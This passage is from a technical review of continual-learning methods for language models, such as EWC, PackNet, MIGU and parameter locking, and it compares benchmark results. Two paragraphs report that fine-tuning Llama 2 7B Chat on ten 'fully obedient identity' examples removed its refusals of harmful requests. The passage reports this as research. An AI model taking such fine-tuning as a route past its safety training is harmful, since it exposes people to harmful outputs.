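The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If the model's knowledge is a probability distribution over weights, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}},D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}}\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}.$$

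The second term on the right contains all the information about the weights from the old data, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$, with precision (inverse variance) $F_i$ for each weight. The logarithm of this Gaussian is the negative of the penalty with $\lambda=1$.

Using only the diagonal treats each weight as independent of the others, which can protect weights more than necessary. In the earlier example, where the old task depended only on the sum of two weights, EWC would resist changing them even if the changes cancelled out.

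Even the diagonal can take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the amount grows with the number of possible outputs, and a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. Trainers can instead estimate the diagonal from the correct answers in a sample. For image classifiers, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found 200 examples sufficient. The trainer has to compute the scores before deleting the old data, and then store a score and an old value for every trainable weight.

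### PackNet

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2018) locks weights completely instead of penalizing changes to them. According to Vitalab's summary (2018), the method trains a network on the first task, prunes the smallest 50% or 75% of its weights by setting them to zero, and retrains the remaining weights on the same task to recover lost performance. It then locks those weights, trains the pruned ones on the second task, and repeats the cycle for later tasks. A mask for each task records which weights that task uses, so training on new tasks doesn't reduce performance on old ones. However, the network must be told which task each input belongs to.

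Mallya and Lazebnik added three fine-grained classification tasks to an image classifier and came close to the accuracy of separate networks. *PackNet* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, attributes this to the method's freedom to change weights in every layer. Pruning also frees weights that scoring alone would not, because it makes the network perform the old task with fewer weights. Pruning a language model would be riskier, because zeroing half the weights could destroy general abilities that the retraining data did not cover.

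### Scores for the old task and scores for the new one

EWC and PackNet identify the weights that matter for the old task and protect them, while other methods identify the weights that matter for the new task, train those and lock the rest. Confusing the two kinds of selection would swap the locked and trainable weights.

Suppose a layer has 100 weights. The old and new tasks each need 30 of them, including 20 that both need. Locking the old task's weights leaves the new task only 10 of its 30, which risks over-protection. Training only the new task's weights gives it all 30 but changes 20 that the old task needs, which risks forgetting. The two approaches would protect the old task equally well only if the tasks shared no weights.

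| Score | Task it describes | Treatment of high-scoring weights | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradients (EWC) | Old | Hold near old values | Old data, before deleting it |
| Weight size (PackNet) | Old | Lock | Old data, to retrain after pruning |
| Weight size times input activity | Old | Lock | A few hundred old or similar examples |
| Size of past updates | Old | Lock | A separate fine-tuning run per task |
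| Relevance traced back from the output | Old | Slow down | A separately fine-tuned model per task |
| Output size | New | Train, and lock the rest | The current batch |
| Gradient size | New | Train, and lock the rest | The current batch |

### Output size

Scoring weights on the new task is useful when the old data no longer exist. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2024) observed in *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models* that different tasks produce large outputs in different parts of a layer. Their method, MIGU, uses this pattern so that different tasks tend to update different weights. Each output of a layer is $h_i = x\cdot w_i$, where $x$ is the input and $w_i$ is the set of weights feeding that output. MIGU averages the absolute outputs over the tokens in a batch and usually updates only the weights feeding the largest 30%. It computes a new mask for every batch and adds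 about 10% to training time.

One experiment separates old learning from new. It continues RoBERTa's pretraining on six collections of reviews and academic papers, one after another, then tests each subject with a classification task. DAS, a rival method, slows updates to weights that were important for earlier collections.

| Method | First two collections | Last two collections |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 82.1% |
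| DAS | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| MIGU | 80.1% | 82.4% |

Compared with unprotected training, DAS kept slightly more of the early material but learned less of the late material, while MIGU did better on both. All of these differences were less than one point.

Du and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on code with LoRA. The model's scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, were similar with and without MIGU. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error on 164 problems is about 3.6 points, so HumanEval could easily miss a small loss in code learning. The model's average on three tests of common sense and science was 59.4% with MIGU and 58.4% without.

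MIGU's largest gain came on 15 classification and reading tasks, where it raised LoRA's final average from 46.0% to 61.2%. The learning rate may explain part of that gain. Du and colleagues ran LoRA at a rate of 0.001. On a shorter sequence of four tasks, unprotected full fine-tuning averaged 22.2% at that rate and 76.1% at 0.00003, a far larger difference than any mask made. LoRA often suits higher rates than full fine-tuning, but a mask that blocks most updates could still be compensating for a rate that was too high.

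### Source-shielded updates

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, compared masks based on old data with masks based on new data. They took OLMo 2, an open model that follows instructions in English, and trained it on plain text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. Before this training, they ran 500 examples of the model's original instruction data through it and scored each weight:

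$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert$$

Here $\lVert x_j\rVert$ measures how active input $j$ was over those examples. The score comes from Wanda, a pruning method, and identifies weights that the old skills depend on. Yamaguchi and colleagues added up the scores in each column of a weight matrix and locked the half of the columns with the highest totals.

The table gives averages over the five languages for the model with 7 billion weights. The chat tasks cover following instructions, conversation and school mathematics in English. The translation score, out of 100, measures overlap with a reference translation.

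| Method | How it chooses locks | Loss on English chat tasks | Translation into new language | Reading comprehension in new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 20.1 | 33.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | No locks | 34.1% | 30.7 | 39.3% |
| GMT | Smaller gradients on new text | 27.7% | 30.9 | 38.5% |
| HFT | Random matrices | 18.0% | 29.8 | 37.7% |
| Random columns | Random | 18.2% | 30.2 | 39.4% |
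| Source-shielded updates | Activity on old data | 5.9% | 31.0 | 40.3% |
| AdaLoRA | All original weights | 9.0% | 19.9 | 31.8% |

Source-shielded updates reduced the performance loss on English tasks by more than four-fifths, and the model learned the new languages at least as well as with full fine-tuning. GMT, which trains the weights with the largest gradients on the new text, reduced English ability more than locking weights at random did. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that plain text lacks the conversational format of the old tasks, so following the text's gradients damages the weights that handle this format. The GMT model mixed another language into 16.9% of its answers to English instructions, compared with 1.0% for the source-shielded model.

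AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, seems to have protected the model too much here. It kept most of the English skills, but on translation it scored 10.8 points below full fine-tuning and slightly below the original model. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not search exhaustively for each method's best settings, so a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

The exact scoring formula seems to matter much less than having old data to compute the score from. In experiments with Igbo, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced Wanda's score with Fisher information or the score from SparseGPT, another pruning method. The average performance drop on English-only tasks was 4.0% with Wanda, 3.5% with Fisher information and 4.3% with SparseGPT, compared with 13.5% for random columns and 17.9% for columns chosen by weight size alone. Weight size is a poor guide in an ordinary model, though it can work in PackNet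 because retraining adapts the network to the choice.

The old data can also come from outside the original training set. Scores computed from the public Alpaca instructions gave results within one point of those from OLMo's own data, and 128 examples did about as well as 500. The mask also preserved programming ability fairly well. Averaged over the five languages, the 7-billion-weight model's HumanEval score fell by 10.4% with source-shielded updates and by 49.7% with full fine-tuning.

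### Columns, rows and single weights

Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept the score and the locked share the same while changing the unit. These are the results for Igbo.

| Unit locked | Following English instructions | School mathematics | Translation into Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 79.6% | 23.0 |
| Columns | 67.0% | 75.6% | 37.1 |
| Rows | 54.8% | 67.5% | 36.9 |
| Single weights | 45.7% | 65.7% | 38.3 |

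Models with locked columns scored about one point lower in translation than models with single weights locked, but kept 21 points more in following instructions. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that a locked column leaves one output of the layer unchanged. This conflicts with their definition of a column as the weights that carry one input to every output. Fixing how the layer computes one output requires locking a row.

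A likelier reason is that locking a column removes the effect of a very active input altogether. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, output $i$ changes by $\sum_j \Delta W_{ij}x_j$, so a free weight attached to a large input can do a lot of damage. Take a layer with inputs of 10 and 1 and the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.3\\ 0.02 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Wanda scores are 5 and 0.3 in the top row, and 0.2 and 0.1 in the bottom row. Locking the two highest-scoring weights therefore leaves the bottom row free. If each free weight then rises by 0.1, the second output changes by 1.1. Locking the higher-scoring column instead limits the change in each output to 0.1. Selecting weights individually leaves the 0.02 weight free because it is small, even though its input is large.

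### Size of past updates

Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, score weights by how far earlier training moved them, to identify the ones the old task needs. They briefly fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each task and compute $|\theta_j^{(i)}-\theta_j^{(0)}|$, the distance between weight $j$ after training on task $i$ and its starting value. The 1% of weights that moved furthest form the task's core, which stays locked during later tasks.

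Tasks are trained together if their cores overlap enough. Overlap is the number of weights in both cores divided by the number in either, and the threshold is 0.1. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the weights, would score only about 0.005. Grouping requires data from all the tasks at the start, which may not be available when tasks arrive one at a time.

Wang and colleagues tested forgetting on Llama 2 7B with two tasks, school mathematics and following open-ended instructions, in both orders. Changes are in points on a 100-point scale.

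| Method | Mathematics first: change in mathematics | Gain in instructions | Instructions first: change in instructions | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −24.5 | +13.4 | −16.7 | +20.2 |
| Training in stages | −16.2 | +12.6 | −12.3 | +17.5 |
| Core isolation | −5.7 | +12.2 | −4.8 | +18.8 |

Locking the core weights prevented over 70% of the forgetting but slightly reduced the gain on the new task, by 1.2 points in one task order and 1.4 in the other. The full method also copies each task's core weights into a shared model and blends the remaining weights, and these steps may account for part of the benefit. Locking a random 1% of the weights instead would show how much the score itself contributed.

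The size of a weight's update can be a misleading measure of its importance. A weight that the pretrained model already uses well for mathematics may hardly move during training on mathematics. It then gets a low score and no protection, although training on a later task can still damage it. Another weight may get a high score because it moves a long way, but in a direction that barely affects the loss.

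### Relevance traced back from the output

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, instead estimate how much each weight contributes to the model's answers. They start from the score of the predicted next token and pass it backwards, dividing it at every layer in proportion to each contribution. If inputs $a_k$ and weights $w_k$ produce an output with relevance $R$, then

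$$R(w_i) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{a_iw_i}{\sum_k a_kw_k}\,R.$$

Half of each contribution's relevance goes to the weight, and the other half goes to the input and from there to the previous layer. For example, suppose an output of 6 has relevance 6 and is the sum of $2\times2$ and $1\times2$. The contributions are 4 and 2, so the weights receive relevance 2 and 1.

Liu and colleagues compute these scores in a model fine-tuned on each task alone, using only examples it answers correctly. High scores therefore mark weights that are important for old tasks. During later training, they multiply each weight's gradient by one minus its highest score on any earlier task. As with SPG, the Adam optimiser could largely cancel this reduction if it stays constant.

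Their results include only final scores, but the last task's final score also measures new learning, because no later training has affected it. The table shows that score separately from the average score on the earlier tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Unprotected: earlier tasks | Unprotected: last task | Relevance scores: earlier tasks | Relevance scores: last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TRACE | 35.9 | 39.6 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
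| Llama 3.2 3B, Concept-1K | 13.6 | 15.6 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, Concept-1K | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

With Llama, the method raised scores on the earlier tasks without lowering the score on the last one. But the last task in TRACE was simplifying German text, which is a weak test of new learning. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, gained 2.5 points on the earlier tasks and lost 1.6 points on the last.

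### How importance changes during a sequence

Liu and colleagues also used relevance to compare summarising with code completion in Llama 3.2 3B. The most important weights for the two tasks overlapped little in any layer when they fine-tuned a separate model on each task, but overlapped much more when they trained one model on summarising and then on code. They conclude that training on code changed weights that summarising relied on.

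If so, masks from separate models could mislead a trainer. In the model that learned both summarising and coding, the tasks competed for many of the same weights, yet the separate masks would suggest that the tasks need different weights and that locking one set leaves the other free. A mask made earlier might also miss weights that summarising had come to rely on.

The measure may explain some of the increase. A weight's relevance is proportional to its value, and both tasks' scores use the same values in the sequential model but different values in separate models. Scoring both tasks in a model trained only on summarising would help show how much of the overlap comes from learning the second task.

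### From neurons to interpretable features

The methods so far assume that some weights belong mainly to one task. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption often fails in language models and that tuning the strength of EWC cannot fix the problem. They trained Gemma-2 9B with LoRA on the eight TRACE tasks. In the table, the new-task score is the average of the scores measured just after the model learns each task, and retention is the share of that score left at the end of the sequence.

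| Training | New-task score | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56.4 | 69.3% |
| EWC, $\lambda=100$ | 58.4 | 89.6% |
| EWC, $\lambda=10{,}000$ | 41.2 | 99.1% |

With the weaker penalty, the model learned well but lost about 10% of each task's score. The stronger penalty nearly stopped forgetting, but intransigence was 15.2 points, though these figures come from a single run. An intermediate strength of 1,000 did not avoid the trade-off. Its final average on validation data was 49.8, compared with 55.4 at a strength of 100.

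Ning and colleagues attribute this partly to polysemanticity, in which one neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder can help separate those concepts. This additional network converts the model's internal numbers for a token into a much longer list of mostly zeros, then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Training it to use few entries at a time encourages each entry, called an interpretable feature, to respond to a single concept. For Gemma, the autoencoders turned 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. The median neuron contributed to between 500 and 1,350 of them, depending on the layer.

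They then measured how protecting one task affects others. Each neuron changes the model's activations along a fixed direction, and each interpretable feature also has a direction. For every pair of tasks, they selected the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher information on one task and calculated how much of each feature's direction lay in the space those neurons span. On TRACE, protecting these neurons constrained the other task's features 91% as strongly as the protected task's own. On MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, the figure was 96%. Protecting interpretable features instead reduced it to 43% on TRACE and 61% on MedCL.

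The comparison somewhat favours features, because it uses them to define what each task needs. It also measures geometry rather than learning. In the source-shielded results, columns chosen with old data preserved far more than random ones, so weight scores can still be useful. But those locks protected the inputs to a layer, while Ning and colleagues selected neurons, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

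### A limit on change and a required minimum

EWC penalises every change to an important weight, so a model can reduce the penalty by learning less. Ning and colleagues give features two kinds of limit. Let $d_i$ be the average change in feature $i$ during training. Features to preserve may change by at most $\varepsilon_s$, while a feature the new task uses must change by at least $\varepsilon_p m_i$, where $m_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the task uses it. The training loss is

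$$L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_i p_i\max(0,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_i\max(0,\varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2.$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $p_i$ measures how much feature $i$ needs preserving, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalty strengths. If the limit $\varepsilon_s$ is 0.2, a change of 0.15 adds no penalty and a change of 0.5 adds 0.09 before weighting. The task's loss determines the direction of the required minimum change. EWC is the special case that uses weights instead of features, sets the limit to zero and requires no minimum change.

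The squared terms follow from the limits themselves. For each one, Ning and colleagues introduce a multiplier $\mu\ge0$ and give it a cost:

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\left[\mu(d-\varepsilon)-a\mu^2\right] = \frac{\max(0,d-\varepsilon)^2}{4a}$$

The penalty is therefore zero while the model respects the limit and grows with the square of any violation.

The method has two versions. The data-free version keeps no old examples and sets $p_i=1-m_i$, so it preserves whatever the new task does not use. Like MIGU, it relies on a score for the new task. The replay version stores the model's internal numbers for 200 sequences from each old task and preserves every feature on those inputs, so it directly protects what the old tasks used.

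In a single-run test of the data-free version, the final average was 35.1 with neither penalty, 38.5 with only the required minimum change in the new task's features, 48.0 with only the limit on change, and 53.8 with both. Adding the minimum to the limit raised the new-task score only from 57.7 to 59.2, but raised retention from 84.5% to 90.8%. The minimum apparently helped mainly by steering change away from other features.

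### Results on TRACE and MedCL

The table shows averages over three runs with Gemma. *SAE-FD* also stores old internal states but trains the model to match them closely. O-LoRA adds new LoRA weights for every task.

| Method | TRACE: new-task score | Retention | Final average | MedCL: new-task score | Retention | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56.4 | 69.3% | 37.9 | 66.7 | 74.5% | 48.2 |
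| EWC | 58.4 | 89.6% | 52.4 | 65.3 | 74.7% | 47.7 |
| Features, data-free | 58.0 | 93.2% | 53.9 | 63.5 | 80.5% | 50.1 |
| Features, replay | 57.0 | 97.0% | 55.9 | 66.2 | 92.6% | 62.0 |
| SAE-FD | 59.1 | 95.6% | 56.5 | 62.3 | 83.2% | 51.9 |
| O-LoRA | 64.8 | 96.5% | 62.7 | 57.6 | 86.3% | 50.9 |

On TRACE, the data-free version beat EWC by 1.5 points. That is about one standard deviation across runs, so the result is weak evidence that features are better units than weights. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 1.1 points and the runs varied less. On that model, EWC retained more (97.3% versus 93.0%) but scored 4.2 points lower on new tasks.

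EWC beat unprotected training by 14.5 points on TRACE, but Liu and colleagues found that it scored almost 14 points lower, which they attributed to poor estimates of Fisher information. An unsuitable penalty strength seems at least as likely a cause, given how sharply the results of Ning and colleagues depended on penalty strength.

The averages also don't show that the data-free version did worse than EWC on open-ended tasks. At the end of TRACE, it scored 52.3 on summarising meetings, against 66.2 for EWC. In a single run with Llama, EWC led on summaries by 22 points. EWC also scored 56.4 on code completion, against 54.1 for the data-free version, but only 39.1 on classifying monetary policy statements, against 70.0. EWC may have done better on summaries because it computed its importance scores from the summaries themselves, whereas the data-free version relied only on which features each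 later task used. Storing old states raised Gemma's summarising score to 63.0.

The replay version scored 10.1 points higher than SAE-FD on MedCL, but 8.6 of those points came from two of the ten tasks. On one of them, PubHealth, it scored 86.2%, while no other method exceeded 28%. It also trained faster than SAE-FD, taking 2.3 seconds per step instead of 6.5.

The data-free version stores 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC and 1.4 gigabytes for the replay version. But both feature methods need a good sparse autoencoder for the model being trained. Gemma has public ones. Those available for Llama captured only about 57% of the variation in its activations on the training data, so Ning and colleagues trained their own, which captured about 90%.

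## Deciding how many weights to lock

An importance score ranks the weights but does not determine how many to lock. Several research groups have varied the locked share while keeping the rest of their method the same. Locking more weights usually preserved more of what the model could already do and eventually reduced new learning. The share at which learning suffered varied widely. It was about a tenth of the model's layers in one experiment, while a model in another learned well with 99.9% of its weights locked.

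### Fisher-guided gradient masking

In *FGGM*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five values for the share of weights to lock in Qwen2 1.5B, a small open model. Their method, Fisher-guided gradient masking, scores each weight by its Fisher information on the new task. It sums the scores of the weights that feed each output of a layer, trains the groups with the highest totals and locks the rest. It chooses which weights to lock again for each task, so a weight locked for one task may be trained on the next.

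The table shows the results after training on the eight TRACE tasks. General ability is the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, common sense and mathematics. The last column gives the improvement in the TRACE score over the untrained model, as a share of the improvement from unprotected training.

| Locked share | General ability | TRACE score | Share of unprotected gain |
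|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.45 | 31.19 | – |
| 0% (unprotected) | 50.89 | 49.22 | 100% |
| 50% | 53.81 | 49.56 | 102% |
| 60% | 53.92 | 48.23 | 95% |
| 70% | 55.75 | 46.00 | 82% |
| 80% | 56.21 | 44.85 | 76% |
| 90% | 57.65 | 40.12 | 50% |

Locking half of the weights did not lower the TRACE score, but locking 90% removed about half of the gain. The loss of new learning may have been even larger, because the TRACE score combines learning with forgetting, and Tan and colleagues do not report the two separately. If heavier locking reduced forgetting between the tasks, as intended, learning must have fallen by more than the 9.1-point difference between the unprotected run and the 90% run.

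Most of the rise in general ability was improvement over the original model rather than retention. Unprotected training lowered general ability by only 1.6 points, and locking half of the weights was enough to bring it above its original level. With 90% locked, the model scored 5.2 points higher than before training on TRACE, perhaps because training had taught it to answer test questions in a suitable format. A trainer who only wanted to keep the original abilities would have had no reason to lock more than half of the weights.

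Tan and colleagues define the masking rate $\alpha$ inconsistently. They write that an $\alpha$ of 0.7 leaves the top 30% of weights trainable, but their formula trains every weight whose score is above the $1-\alpha$ quantile, which would be the top 70%. The TRACE score fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, which fits the text, because a higher $\alpha$ would lock more weights under the text's definition but free more under the formula.

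All five runs used the same learning rate. With an Adam-type optimiser, each free weight moves about as far per step regardless of how many others are locked, so the model changes less overall when fewer weights are free. A higher learning rate might have recovered some of the learning lost when 90% of the weights were locked.

Grouping weights by input instead of output also lowered the TRACE score, from 46.0 to 43.2 when 70% of weights were locked. This loss was almost as large as the one from raising the locked share from 50% to 70%. Source-shielded updates worked better with weights grouped by input, but that method chose weights by their importance to old tasks.

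Tan and colleagues also trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on 110,000 coding examples, with 70% of the weights locked. They tested it on HumanEval at eight points during training. It scored between 17.1% and 25.0%, higher each time than a model trained without locks. HumanEval is too small to detect a modest difference, but the results show no sign that the locks prevented the model from learning to code.

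### Half fine-tuning

Half fine-tuning, the method in *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), locks a new random half of the weights for each task. Within each layer, it locks two of the four attention matrices and one or two of the three feed-forward matrices. It always trains the input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the output layer.

Drawing a new random half of the matrices to lock for each task prevents the locks from accumulating, and only about 0.4% of the matrices would stay locked through eight tasks. But it also gives any particular matrix little protection. A matrix that matters to the first task has a 1 in 128 chance of staying locked during the next seven. The method mainly limits how far the weights move in total. Hui and colleagues found that a matrix's distance from its starting values grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks it was trainable for.

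They tested several versions on TRACE with Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column shows the average score just after the model learned each task. This equals the final average minus backward transfer, because their formula for backward transfer divides by the number of tasks. The figure would be up to 1.3 points lower if they had divided by one less than the number of tasks, as is usual.

| Weights trained on each task | Final average | BWT | Average just after learning |
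|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.7 | −10.2 | 55.9 |
| Half the matrices, chosen across the whole model | 46.9 | −9.2 | 56.1 |
| Every other layer | 47.9 | −8.3 | 56.2 |
| Half of each layer | 51.3 | −5.6 | 56.9 |
| 39% of each layer | 49.6 | −5.6 | 55.2 |
| 61% of each layer | 49.9 | −5.6 | 55.5 |
| Half of each layer, with embeddings and output layer locked | 46.1 | −2.2 | 48.3 |

New learning did not fall in any of the first three versions with half of their weights locked. Changing the trained share from 39% to 61% also made little difference. Spreading the locks evenly over every layer raised the final average by 4.4 points compared with choosing which matrices to lock from the whole model.

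The last row is a clear case of over-protection. The embeddings and output layer contain only about 4% of this model's weights, but locking them lowered the average measured just after learning by 8.6 points. The usual measures would not have shown the problem, because BWT was the best in the table and the final average was slightly higher than with no locks. Hui and colleagues found a large drop on ScienceQA, which could account for most of the difference because the average covers only eight tasks.

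Half fine-tuning may also limit gains in coding, even when its average score is higher. When Hui and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a broad collection of instructions, half fine-tuning averaged 42.9 over six tests of general ability, compared with 41.0 for full fine-tuning, and preserved more factual knowledge. But full fine-tuning raised the HumanEval coding score from 26.2% to 36.9%, while half fine-tuning raised it only to 34.6%, a gain about a fifth smaller. This shortfall may have been due to chance, since half fine-tuning was 1.1 points ahead on HumanEval with the 13-billion-weight model.

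A trainer can also reset weights after training instead of locking them during it. Hui and colleagues reset half of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat to their pretrained values. The model's average score on three tests of factual knowledge rose from 5.7 to 13.7, recovering just under half of what it had lost since pretraining, but it also lost a little under half of its gain in general ability. Locking weights during training avoids this extra step, and half fine-tuning took about 30% less time than full fine-tuning.

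### Locking the bottom layers

Zheng and colleagues chose which layers to lock by studying how performance had collapsed and recovered in their model trained on biographies of invented people. They call such recoverable losses *spurious forgetting*. In their account, performance depends on both a model's knowledge and its task alignment, meaning how well it applies that knowledge to a particular kind of task. The first steps of new training can undo this alignment while leaving most of the knowledge intact.

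A similar collapse occurred in safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful request in a test, but it refused none after being trained on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Training on ten refusals then restored the refusal rate to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model everything from its original safety training, so most of that learning must have survived.

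The changes that undid the old alignment seemed to begin in the bottom layers, which process the input first. Zheng and colleagues therefore locked those layers and the input embeddings so that the model would reuse its old alignment while learning about new people. The table shows accuracy on both sets of questions after the second task.

| Method | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
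| EWC, $\lambda=10^6$ | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| EWC, $\lambda=10^7$ | 9.3% | 94.4% |
| Bottom 8 layers locked | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers locked, stopped early | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers locked, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |

Locking seven layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without reducing final accuracy on the new ones. The stronger EWC penalty did worse on both. But locking had drawbacks that the final scores do not show: the model learned the new task more slowly as Zheng and colleagues locked more layers, from one to nine, and with many layers locked it also forgot more late in training. Stopping training once accuracy on the new task passed 99% avoided some of that forgetting.

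Zheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on a stack of $L$ linear layers. If each layer's weights have size at most $\delta$ and training changes them by at most $\epsilon$, the final output changes by at most

$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X^0\rVert,$$

where $X^0$ is the input. Locking some layers reduces the number that can contribute to the change. But the bound treats all layers alike, so it would support locking the top layers just as well. The case for the bottom ones depends on the measurements.

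The questions about old and new people had the same format, so the model could easily reuse the old alignment. Zheng and colleagues found that they had to lock fewer weights for other new tasks. In the table below, the TRACE and fact-editing results are for Llama 3 8B, and the results on Concept-1K, a benchmark of new knowledge, are for Pythia 410M. All results are averages at the end of the sequence.

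| Bottom layers locked | TRACE | Edited facts | Concept-1K, training questions | Concept-1K, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 62.5% | 36.0% | 12.6% |
| 1, after the first task | 47.8 | 70.9% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| 2, after the first task | 48.8 | 70.7% | 42.2% | 14.2% |
| 3, after the first task | 50.3 | 56.3% | 39.6% | 9.4% |
| 3, from the start | 53.2 | 53.8% | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 6, from the start | 51.9 | 51.5% | 30.3% | 7.2% |

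On TRACE, locking three layers from the start gave the highest score, 5.8 points above unprotected training. The same locks lowered the score on edited facts by 8.7 points. Three layers are about a tenth of either model's depth, so locking even a small share of the layers can be too much when the task requires new knowledge. Zheng and colleagues recommend locking three to six layers from the start when new tasks resemble what the model already does, and waiting until after the first task to lock one or two layers when the format and knowledge are both new.

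Their safety experiment shows why old-task scores alone are not enough to decide how many weights to lock. After training on the ten identity examples, the model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests with no layers locked, 79.6% with three locked and 1.2% with six. Locking six layers preserved the model's earlier behaviour, but it may have done so by preventing the model from learning the new examples at all.

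### Training one weight in a thousand

*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) presents PIECE, a method that updates only 0.1% of the weights on each task, or about 8 million weights in Llama 3 8B. PIECE scores every weight on the new task before training and keeps the resulting mask until the task is finished.

One version, PIECE-F, uses Fisher information, as Tan and colleagues do. The other, PIECE-S, uses

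$$S_i = \frac{|\text{mean}(g_i)|}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(g_i^2)+\xi}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$ on each example and $\xi$ is a small constant. Suppose a weight's gradient is 2 on half of the examples and −2 on the rest. Its Fisher score is 4, but its PIECE-S score is 0, because moving it either way would help some examples and harm as many others. A weight with a gradient of 0.1 on every example has a Fisher score of only 0.01, but its PIECE-S score is close to 1. PIECE-S therefore favours weights that can move in one direction and improve most of the answers.

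Wang and colleagues trained on TRACE with 1,000 examples per task and moved Py150, the code-completion task, to the end. Its final score therefore measures how well the model learns an open-ended task late in the sequence. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, which scored 34.2% on HumanEval before training. As before, the average just after learning is calculated from the final average and BWT.

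| Method | Weights trained per task | HumanEval afterwards | Final TRACE average | Average just after learning | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 39.2 | 49.9 | 53.1 |
| PIECE-F | 0.1% | 29.9% | 50.1 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| PIECE-S | 0.1% | 32.3% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 59.2 |
| MIGU | 0.1% at a time | 0% | 37.7 | 47.7 | 54.3 |
| Normalisation weights only | 0.003% | 27.4% | 30.4 | 32.3 | 23.5 |

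Both versions of PIECE learned the tasks at least as well as full fine-tuning and forgot much less. But full fine-tuning is a weak baseline for code completion, because the fully fine-tuned model had already lost much of what it knew by the time it reached that task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that locking weights made code completion easier to learn. A fresh copy of the original model, trained only on code completion, would have shown more clearly whether PIECE limited learning.

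Locking nearly all the weights did not guarantee retention. MIGU also trained 0.1% of the weights at a time, yet the model could no longer solve any HumanEval problem. If MIGU drew a new mask for every batch, as in its original form, it may have changed far more than 0.1% of the weights in total. PIECE would change at most 0.8% over eight tasks, even if it chose different weights for each one. The zero score may also reflect spurious forgetting, because a model that has just learned to write the next line of a program may stop before it has written a whole function.

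The model learned much less when training changed only the normalisation weights, which rescale a layer's internal numbers. This shows that a model can have too few trainable weights, but not exactly how few is too few, because these weights differ from the ones PIECE trains in kind as well as number.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of weights they trained. Raising it above 0.1% improved scores just after learning up to a point, but training 5% did worse than training 1%, and larger shares caused much more forgetting. They used the same learning rate for most methods, so a better rate for 5% might have changed the ranking.

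The results for Qwen3 14B are less consistent. After one pass through each task's data, PIECE-F scored 23.2 on code completion and full fine-tuning 26.9, while PIECE-S scored 47.3 and LoRA 53.2. LoRA's score shows that the model could learn the task, so PIECE-F may have trained too few of the right weights for such a short run. PIECE-F's reported TRACE average of 49.8 obscures this weakness and also seems to be wrong, since its eight task scores average 43.6.

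### What "too many weights" means

Tan and colleagues lost half of the new learning while training about 150 million weights. Wang and colleagues detected no loss while training about 8 million, even though PIECE-F selected those weights with the same kind of score. The models differed in size, and Wang and colleagues' tasks had fewer examples to learn from, but no single percentage could describe both results. The locked share is a useful setting to adjust within one method, model and kind of task, but it means little when applied to another.

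A model has too many locked weights when the free ones cannot make the changes that the new task requires. Iordache and Burceanu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Regimes Define Distinct Continual Learning Problems*, derive an inequality that helps to estimate this. Let $J$ be the training loss, including any penalty for changing old knowledge, and let $P_S$ set the gradient to zero for every locked weight. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step gives

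$$J(\theta^+) \le J(\theta)-\eta\left(1-\frac{K\eta}{2}\right)\lVert P_S\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The guaranteed improvement depends on the squared gradient of the free weights, however many there are.

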